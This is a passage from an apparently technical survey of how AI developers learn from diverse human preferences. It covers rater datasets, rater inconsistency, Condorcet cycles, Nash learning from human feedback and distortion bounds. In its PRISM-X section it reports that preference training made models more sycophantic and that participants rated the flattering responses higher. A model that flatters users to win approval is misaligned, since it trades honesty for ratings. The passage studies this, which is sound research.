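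Suppose a participant uses sliders to score four responses 90, 70, 65 and 20. These scores give six comparisons, which can train an ordinary reward model. They also show that the last response was far behind the rest, which is some of the information about strength of preference that comparisons alone leave out. The scores still aren't enough to calculate average utility, because people use the scale differently. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that placing a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which makes each person's scores noisier.

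After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the importance they had given the same qualities in the survey. The conversation, the available models or the design of the task could explain the difference, but the weak correlation shows that what people say they want in general does not reliably predict what they choose.

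### Topics and favourite models

People's backgrounds affected what they talked about. The researchers sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each topic, controlling for conversation type. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people asked more about gender, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

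Most topics still attracted a mixture of people. One cluster of nearly identical messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People preferred different responses even within such clusters, so differences in what they asked can't explain all the disagreement.

The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, since each of the top ten models came first roughly equally often when the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well on controversial subjects and much worse in unguided conversations, while Claude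 2 did the reverse.

To see who gains and who loses from such differences, the researchers simulated choosing one model for everybody. They drew a group of participants, chose the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Groups of 10 or 20 made worse choices than groups of 100. Groups of men chose models that suited women and non-binary people less well. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population at least as well on average but suited non-white people less well. Even the best model for the US sample came first only 45% of the time when a participant saw it alongside three others.

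### Four responses that differ on purpose

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person judged each set of responses, which limits the dataset's use for studying disagreement. Raters can also choose only from the responses they are shown, which may not include one they would prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, examines this second problem and introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that addresses both.

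They give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a response that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular responses, raters will compare one secular response with another, and the dataset will contain nothing about the preference for faith.

To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses edited to express different values along two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, people varied widely on both scales. Nearly all of the 21 language models they tested gave secular, self-expressive responses in English,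 which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Drawing several responses from the same model didn't add much variety. When the model answered a prompt four times, at least one response expressed traditional values in 15% of cases, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. When the researchers instead asked the model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

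They also tested whether the difference affects training. They had an AI judge pick whichever response to PRISM's prompts better expressed a given value, then trained models on those choices. Models trained on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, expressed the value hardly more often than before. Models trained on the deliberately varied responses beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because an AI judge made all the choices, the experiment provides no new evidence about what people prefer, but it does show that varied raters are of little use if the responses are all alike.

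Community Alignment contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. For the opening message, raters saw three deliberately varied responses and one default response. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can show whether they disliked a response's values or found it too long. Because the responses were deliberately varied, raters will probably disagree about them more often than about the responses a chatbot would normally offer, so the dataset can't measure how often ordinary responses divide people.

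### Ratings by age, ethnicity and politics

The HUMAINE study covers only the US and the UK but has many more participants than PRISM. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, recruited 23,404 people for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, in 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall.

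| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in five countries | 23,404 in the US and UK |
| Prompts | Written by the rater | Some fixed, some written by the rater | Written by the rater |
| What raters compare | Responses from up to four of 21 models | Four responses, varied on purpose at the first turn | Conversations with two of 28 models |
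| Answer | Slider, stored as 1 to 100 | Best of four | Win, loss or tie on five questions |
| Several raters per prompt | No | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | No |

Many participants belonged to several groups at once, so a preference shared by older Republicans could come from their age or their politics. To separate the two, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties and gave each chatbot $i$ a score with four parts:

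$$r_i = \theta_i + u_{i,\text{age}} + u_{i,\text{ethnicity}} + u_{i,\text{politics}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the chatbot's general score, and each $u$ is an adjustment for one of the rater's groups. Age made the most difference. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

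A small change in preference can change a chatbot's rank. Suppose chatbot A's general score is 0.2 above B's, and the adjustments for people over 54 lower A's score by 0.4 and raise B's by 0.1. Among these people, A is then 0.3 behind B, but its predicted share of wins, ignoring ties, only falls from 55% to 43%. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots in the study had statistically indistinguishable scores, so they could change places even more easily.

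The software that chose the pairs favoured matches with uncertain outcomes, which sorts close rivals faster. As a result, the raw win rates don't describe randomly chosen pairs, and the choice of pairs can affect the fitted scores, as in the earlier example with five raters.

Participants gave ties 10% of the time when they judged the conversation overall and 65% of the time when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Two chatbots may be equally trustworthy, or a short chat about dinner may give participants no reason to think about trust. Without a tie option, they would have had to choose a winner in all of these cases.

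### How little a profile predicts

Groups differ in their judgments, but these differences explain only a small part of how individuals judge. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts. They also collected the raters' demographics and measured their values, empathy and moral attitudes.

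These traits explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, or 7% when the researchers also accounted for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that the prompts account for most of the variation by design, since they range from innocent to alarming. The 2% is a share of all the variation, so the traits would explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters. They still explain too little for a guess from someone's profile to replace that person's own answers.

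In a follow-up to PRISM, learning from each person's own answers brought only a modest gain. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants after almost two years and had them compare four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. Three versions used the same small model. The researchers trained two of these with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. One learned from everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the other also learned a short code for each participant that identified whose preferences to follow. The fourth version was either the same small model or a larger one, given a written description of the participant.

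| Version | Share of trials in which its first response was the favourite |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on PRISM, with a code for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Original or larger model, given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

The version with personal codes led the pooled version by 3.3 points, a borderline statistically significant difference, and participants rated it only 1.5 points higher out of 100 after full conversations. The pooled version had a larger lead over the original model, although much of that lead reflected longer responses. The small gain from personal codes may mean that people want much the same things from a chatbot, or that 19 rated sets of responses, the median per PRISM participant, are too few to learn one person's taste. The training also made both versions more sycophantic, and participants gave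 higher ratings to sycophantic responses.

### One person, two answers

When returning participants saw the instructions for AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. That is an easy statement to agree with, though, and 47% edited the text, mostly in small ways. Their judgments of particular models were less consistent. After each set of four conversations, participants rated every model on a slider and ranked all four in the same sitting. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time.

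The two orders had an average Kendall correlation of 0.57. This is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so if there were no ties, about 79% of pairs had the same order both times. Stiennon's raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but if people agree with themselves at about that rate, a good part of the apparent disagreement between two people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

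Two raters can choose differently for three reasons, which call for different remedies. One of them may have been careless or undecided, in which case the difference is noise and collecting more answers will help. They may have understood the question differently, since "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive, or something they can act on. Clearer instructions or separate questions could remove this kind of disagreement. Or they may have understood the question the same way but want different things, as when one mourner wants to hear about faith and another doesn't. More answers or better wording won't resolve that kind of disagreement.

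Asking the same person again helps to identify noise. It can't show whether raters disagree because they interpret the question differently or because they hold different values, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer as consistently as someone with firm values. To separate these two reasons, researchers have to interview raters about how they understood the question, or test whether groups of people respond to the same item in systematically different ways.

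### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences before combining them. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, apparently because they had no opinion and wanted to be cooperative. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people make different choices about the same medical treatment depending on whether they are told about a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

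The paper derives four categories of answer from this research. An answer may come from someone with no real attitude, express a preference formed on the spot, be an artefact of the question or the task, or express a genuine preference. The categories have no sharp boundaries, and even a genuine preference can be unsettled. The paper proposes several tests: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing a rater's answers to related questions.

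For the first test, they searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example and the rater's scores | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No real attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or count less |
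| Formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way, interpret with caution |
| Artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The percentages mean less than they seem to. The researchers put a case in the first category if they could think of no sensible reason for anyone to care about the response. All 18 cases about greetings and similar pleasantries therefore ended up there, and none of those about opinions or values did. The search also left out repeated ratings that were close together, so it can't be used to measure how often people contradict themselves.

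A broader count in the same paper suggests that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure is doubtful, partly because the search for similar pairs compared prompts, and in PRISM several models answer each prompt. Of the 136 conflicting pairs the search first produced, only 65 had the same response. In the others, the rater may have liked one response better than another. The paper's tables also give different numbers of similar pairs at the same threshold, 683 in one and 43,933 in another.

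The rater who gave one greeting 10, 50 and 100 might still have supplied consistent comparisons, because PRISM participants rated responses side by side. If a rival greeting had scored 5 on the first occasion and 95 on the last, it would have lost both times, and a reward model trained on comparisons would have received the same record twice. The generosity that Thurstone noticed in judges of handwriting also cancels out here, since it raises both scores. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether the ranking of responses was as unstable as the scores.

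### Two requests about a reactor

The tests of wording use PluriHarms, where each rater scored prompts for harm one at a time. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. For these three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

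In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse. About 8% of answers ranked the two prompts in the opposite order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

Seven pairs are a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. On average, raters scored the second reactor prompt 15 points lower than the first, so many of them seem to have noticed a difference. "Maximize reactor power output" may sound more like engineering than "ignoring alarms" does. Deciding whether that is a mistake about the danger or a reasonable reading of the request requires interpretation, and Ghafouri and colleagues admit that such judgments could be contested.

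### What removing inconsistent raters changes

The paper's strongest claim, made in its summary, is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100, but the detailed results support smaller numbers.

The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the developers dropped the less consistent half, the overall average would rise by about half that, or 6.6 points.

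To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Only the two shares added together come close to 18.6%. A change on one prompt in nine is still considerable for a safety dataset, and it nearly always matters most for borderline prompts, which make up most of PluriHarms.

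There is a further difficulty in how this analysis measures inconsistency. It doesn't use repeated questions, because PluriHarms has none. It sorts prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance of the same rater's scores in random sets of prompts}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all subjects. Suppose one prompt about self-harm asks how to support a friend and another asks for methods. A rater who scores them 10 and 90 adds a lot to the variance within the theme, while one who gives both 90 adds nothing. The second rater therefore counts as more consistent, even though the first drew a sensible distinction. The measure favours people who judge by subject, and if they rate everything on an alarming subject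 as harmful, their average scores will also be higher. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and strictness, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness.

Filtering on such a measure could remove unusual but sincere raters. The paper acknowledges that an answer that looks incoherent might follow from values the researchers don't understand, and that strict thresholds discard valid answers along with noise. True repeats are fairer to these raters, because someone with a rare opinion can pass by giving it twice. They also add little work, since the paper suggests repeating only 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. But even a fair repeat test removes people who are sincerely torn, so the remaining data would overstate how firmly people hold their views. Giving inconsistent raters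 less weight reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Nobody has yet shown that either method produces a better reward model, and the paper calls this an open question.

### When unsteady choices still carry a preference

Economists can reply that someone who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and that the variation measures how weak it is. The Bradley–Terry model was designed for such data and would score A 1.1 higher than the alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people form on the spot, where the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently each time. But they object that the model can't distinguish these preferences from answers that reflect no preference or that depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording.

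These answers do more damage if they lean in one direction. Suppose people who have a preference choose A 90% of the time, which means a score gap of 2.2, and that 40% of all answers come from people who pick at random. A then wins 74% of comparisons and its lead shrinks to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B but understates how clear the preference is. If the same 40% always pick the longer response, and B is longer, A wins only 54% and its lead almost vanishes. If half of all answers come from such people, B comes out ahead, and more data can't correct the bias.

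*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters' condition while they work can also bias their answers in one direction. Whether a rater was calm or exhausted is hidden context, and the reward model learns an average over raters' states. If good and bad days balance out around a stable preference, their effects behave like ordinary noise. But suppose rested raters choose a practical response over a soothing one 60% of the time and strained raters only 40% of the time. If strained raters supply three quarters of the labels, the soothing response wins 55% of comparisons. Checks of agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem, since the raters are all under the same strain. The authors think this could happen when contractors alternate between rating chatbots and reviewing disturbing material. They offer five predictions and a plan for testing them, but they haven't measured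 an effect, and most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation.

### More than one acceptable answer

A rater who wavers between two responses may also think both are good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry that combining raters' answers in such cases discards valid alternatives. Malaysians asked when their country became independent may reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone from Sabah may have good reason to prefer 1963.

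The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not instead of choosing between them. Three people judged the three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. The researchers describe the majority-approved responses that didn't come first as a hidden consensus.

Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% therefore follows from how often participants accepted responses overall, and isn't by itself evidence that they judged from different cultural viewpoints. Their written reasons are better evidence of that, at least for particular prompts.

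Chua and colleagues compare the full set of accepted responses with a method that keeps only the most popular one. An ordinary reward model loses less information than that method, because it scores every response and can give two good ones similar scores. The alternatives disappear later if the KL limit is weak and the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response. Chua and colleagues propose that training should keep a model stable across all valid viewpoints, but they trained neither a reward model nor a policy. They also leave open how a developer would tell a valid minority answer from a wrong one, since both can have the same number of supporters.

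## Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win rates

Even when each rater is consistent, the majority's preferences can be impossible to represent with any set of scores. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank responses A, B and C.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by two to one, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reward model can't reproduce this cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Training with the standard loss gives all three responses equal scores, so the model predicts an even split for every pair.

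*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom represent it. Training with the standard loss may still not produce such scores, as in the earlier example with five raters.

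### A policy that no rival beats

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose replacing scores with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The training data are ordinary comparison records, and the loss is $-\log P(\text{winner beats loser})$. The three probabilities in a cycle don't have to be consistent with a single set of scores, so the model can return 67% for each.

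Without scores, "the best response" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues let two policies compete. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the average of the preference model's verdicts is the first policy's win rate against the second. They look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

which does as well as possible against its toughest rival. A rival can always copy the policy and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee itself more than half. A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee half. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

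In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to a rival that always answers C. If the policy instead gives each response a third of the time, the same rival faces A, B and C equally often and wins 67%, 33% and 50% of those comparisons, an average of 50%. A rival that always answers A or always answers B also averages 50%, so no rival can win more than half the time, and the equal mixture is the equilibrium.

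If the groups differ in size, the mixture changes. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general solution. As long as no group is a majority, A's share is one minus twice the size of group 3, B's is one minus twice the size of group 1, and C's is one minus twice the size of group 2. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the cycle survives:

| Response | People who rank it first | Wins in 200 comparisons | Share in the Nash mixture |
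| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 105 | 50% |
| B | 35% | 110 | 20% |
| C | 25% | 85 | 30% |

A response's share of the mixture isn't proportional to the number of people who rank it first. More people rank B first than C, but B appears less often because it loses to A, the most common response in the mixture. B also has the most wins and therefore the highest pooled score, so RLHF with a very weak KL limit would nearly always give B, the response that Nash learning gives least often.

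Munos and colleagues argue that their solution is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, A narrowly ranks first on the pooled score. If one person in a hundred moves from group 1 to group 2, B ranks first, and without a KL limit the policy switches completely from A to B. The Nash shares change by at most two percentage points. A preference model also depends less on which pairs the developers chose to compare, since it estimates each win rate separately, but only if it has enough data on every kind of pair.

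Social choice theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery. In the 1980s Peter Fishburn studied it as a voting rule that picks the winner by lottery, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it by majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning and its variants emulate this rule.

### The training loop

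A language model can write far too many responses for anyone to list them and solve the game directly. Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium step by step:

1. Pick a prompt at random.
2. Let the current policy write a response $y$, and let an opponent write a response $y'$.
3. Ask the preference model how likely $y$ is to beat $y'$, and subtract one half.
4. Subtract a penalty if $y$ has become more probable than it was under the starting model.
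5. Make $y$ more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative.

As a formula, the reward for a response is

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL limit. If the preference model gives $y$ a 70% chance and the policy has not yet moved, the reward is 0.2.

A policy that plays against itself can get stuck in a cycle. If it mostly answers A, it learns to answer C, then B, then A again. If it always plays against the starting model, it learns to beat that one opponent and may be easy for others to beat. The main algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent in between, whose probabilities are a weighted geometric average of the current policy's and the starting model's. Munos and colleagues prove that with a finite list of responses and exact calculations, the policy itself converges to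 the equilibrium. Other methods for such games often guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. The proof doesn't cover the version for language models, which takes simpler steps and mixes the two models one token at a time.

Each player receives a penalty of $\tau$ times its own KL divergence from the starting model, and the game then has exactly one equilibrium. A rival may still beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time if the rival's penalty is larger.

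With such limits, win rates and scores can lead to different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In an example from the paper, three responses have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the policy can give the best response only if it gives the worst one twice as often. That mixture has an average score of 0.73, above the middle response's 0.69, but the middle response beats it 50.5% of the time. The two measures disagree because the average score includes the full size of the best response's lead, while a win counts as one win however large the lead.

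### The experiments with Reddit summaries

Munos and colleagues tested the method on the summary data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. A preference model with 3 billion parameters matched the human choice on about 78% of high-confidence test pairs, and a reward model of the same size on about 76%. The researchers then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps each, one with ordinary RLHF and the others with versions of Nash learning. To compare two policies, they had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries.

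| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Wins against the RLHF policy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (it plays only the starting model) | 14.8% |

The policy in the second row beat all 13 others in the tournament. The policy in the last row beat the starting model 94% of the time but lost badly to nearly every other policy, which is consistent with the concern about training against a fixed opponent. The results between 0.125 and 0.375 fall and then rise by more than the sampling error of about two points, so part of the 59.8% may be luck in a single training run.

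The paper says it doesn't aim to show that one method is superior, since the two kinds of policy learned from different models. The experiment also can't test the argument from diversity, because a single AI judge gave all the verdicts and there were no groups with different rankings for a mixture to serve. The experiment shows that the method works on a language model and can match or beat a strong RLHF baseline.

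### How much average utility a method can lose

In the student-aid example, RLHF chose the answer with the lower average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large such a loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets half the average utility it could have had.

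In their model, each user assigns every response $x$ a value $u(x)$ between 0 and 1. A user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, so each user follows a separate Bradley–Terry model. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the response they value more, and is not the KL coefficient. When $\beta$ is 5, a user choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, the user does so 62% of the time.

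Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.53 for $\beta = 5$. The policy therefore always achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. If the KL limit restricts the policy, the comparison is with the best policy inside the same limit. The guarantee assumes unlimited comparisons, but it holds whatever the starting model is and however the developers choose the pairs, provided every pair has some chance of coming up.

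The proof is short. A user's choice probability follows an S-shaped curve, which the authors enclose between straight lines. Averaging over all users then gives, for any two policies,

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \beta\left(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\right)$$

where $U$ is average utility, $L$ is 1/4, and $\ell$ is about 0.099 when $\beta$ is 5. Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including this one, so the left side can't be negative. Then $U(\pi)$ must be at least $\ell/L$, or 39%, of $U(\pi')$.

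### Why no method can avoid some loss

The student example shows where the loss comes from. Earlier, each student always picked the answer that was worth more to them. Suppose instead that they choose with $\beta = 5$. The better-off students, 80% of the total, gain 0.1 from the other content and pick it 62% of the time. The low-income students gain 0.9 from the grant information and pick it 99% of the time. Overall, the grant information wins 50% of the comparisons, so the data show no preference even though the grant information has the higher average utility.

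The strong preference is nine times as large as the weak one, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from an even split because the curve flattens out. People with the weak preference can therefore cancel out those with the strong one if there are four times as many of them.

The proof of the lower bound turns this into a worst case. One special response is worth 1 to a fifth of the users and nothing to the rest. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the rest and nothing to that fifth. Every comparison splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response, and with many responses a method will rarely pick it. The average utility is then 0.08 when 0.20 was possible, a ratio of about 2.5. As the weak preference shrinks and the group sizes change to keep the comparisons even, the ratio approaches 2.53. Nash learning matches this bound exactly, so no method can do better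 in the worst case with one comparison per user.

With two or more comparisons from the same user, a method might find the special response from patterns in each user's answers. The bound would still apply to Nash learning, RLHF and any other method that gives little weight to a response that loses to all the others.

### Where RLHF loses more

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, or 6.4 for $\beta = 5$. For large $\beta$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$, so it grows at least twice as fast as Nash learning's.

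A KL limit can make it much worse. The following numbers fit the construction in the proof, with $\beta = 5$. Nearly all comparisons involve response Z, but the starting model almost never produces Z, and the KL limit is too tight for training to change that.

| Response | Worth to 97% of users | Worth to 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
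| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

The scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on their comparisons with Z. Both nearly always lose, but Y has a few devoted supporters and loses slightly less often, so it gets the higher score. The policy can't reach Z, so it chooses Y over X, even though Y has less than a sixth of X's average utility. With $\beta$ at 10 and a much smaller minority, X's average utility can be more than 600 times Y's. A preference model would compare X and Y directly and choose X, which wins 71% of the time. If the developers can also pick which responses appear together in a pair, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

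These are worst cases, and this one requires the responses that raters compare to differ greatly from those the starting model writes. Developers often collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case with a KL limit. They also have no measurements of real users. They give an upper bound on distortion, which is 2.34 if people choose the worse response 1% of the time when the difference between responses is greatest. They call this "quite reasonable", though it means a method could deliver as little as 43% of the possible benefit, which would disappoint most people.

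### How common cycles are

The case for mixing responses depends on cycles, although distortion can occur without them. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three people rank them and the rankings are partly random. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. But this result about Condorcet winners assumes a limit on how much more weight the random process gives to one option than to another. Real responses include some that nearly everyone considers bad, and such agreement makes cycles less likely.

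Pásztor and colleagues counted cycles in a partly artificial setting. They trained one reward model for each of the five qualities marked in HelpSteer2, counting simpler and shorter responses as better, and treated the models as five voters. With 20 responses per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle. The voters represented different criteria rather than different people, and four of the five models agreed with held-out marks only 59% to 65% of the time, so some of the cycles may be errors. Cycles also make no difference to the Nash policy without a KL limit if one response beats the other 19.

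*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines human votes on a selection of chatbots from Chatbot Arena. It finds that GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, making it a Condorcet winner, although the full set of win rates didn't form a consistent order. These win rates compare whole chatbots over many prompts, and averaging could hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

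Measuring majority cycles directly would require many raters for every pair of responses to the same prompt, because with few raters, chance alone produces cycles. If coin flips decided the three contests among A, B and C, a cycle would appear a quarter of the time. The frequency of real majority cycles on ordinary prompts is therefore still largely unknown.

### What a mixture does for the people who lose

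Liu and colleagues show that without a KL limit, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, the policy always gives that response, however large the minority that dislikes it. In the original student-aid example, the Nash policy without a KL limit would never mention the grants. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the policy would mention them about one time in 21 with $\tau$ at 0.1, and almost never with $\tau$ at 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used. The distortion bound does not help here because it becomes infinite when people choose without error, as these students do.

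Nash learning therefore protects minorities only when majorities conflict with one another. Protecting a minority that loses every vote requires some other change, such as keeping several reward functions.

When the policy does mix, the same question can get a different answer each time. Halpern and colleagues point out that the mixture at least reflects the disagreement instead of hiding it. In the study of Malaysian raters by Chua and colleagues, most prompts had at least two responses that a majority accepted, so mixing often wouldn't give most people a response they found unacceptable. Variety does no harm when someone asks for a poem, but someone who asks whether they may deduct an expense from their taxes needs the same answer every time. A mixture also doesn't match responses to the people who prefer them. In the equal cycle, everyone gets their favourite response a third of the time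 and their least favourite just as often.

Nash learning also takes more computation. To rank 20 responses, a reward model scores each one once, while a preference model has 190 pairs to compare. Nash-MD runs both the current policy and the starting model for every token the opponent generates. The difference in training computation has shrunk, however, because several newer RLHF methods also generate two or more responses per prompt.

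### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues keep the preference model but have the players move one after the other, as in economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competing firms. The Leader answers the prompt. The Follower sees that answer and tries to write one that beats it. Knowing this, the Leader does best by choosing the answer that loses least often to its strongest rival.

In the cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, A gets only 40% of the votes against C, B gets 35% against A, and C gets 25% against B. A's losing share is the largest, so the Leader always answers A. The Leader doesn't need to randomise, because the Follower sees the actual answer before responding.

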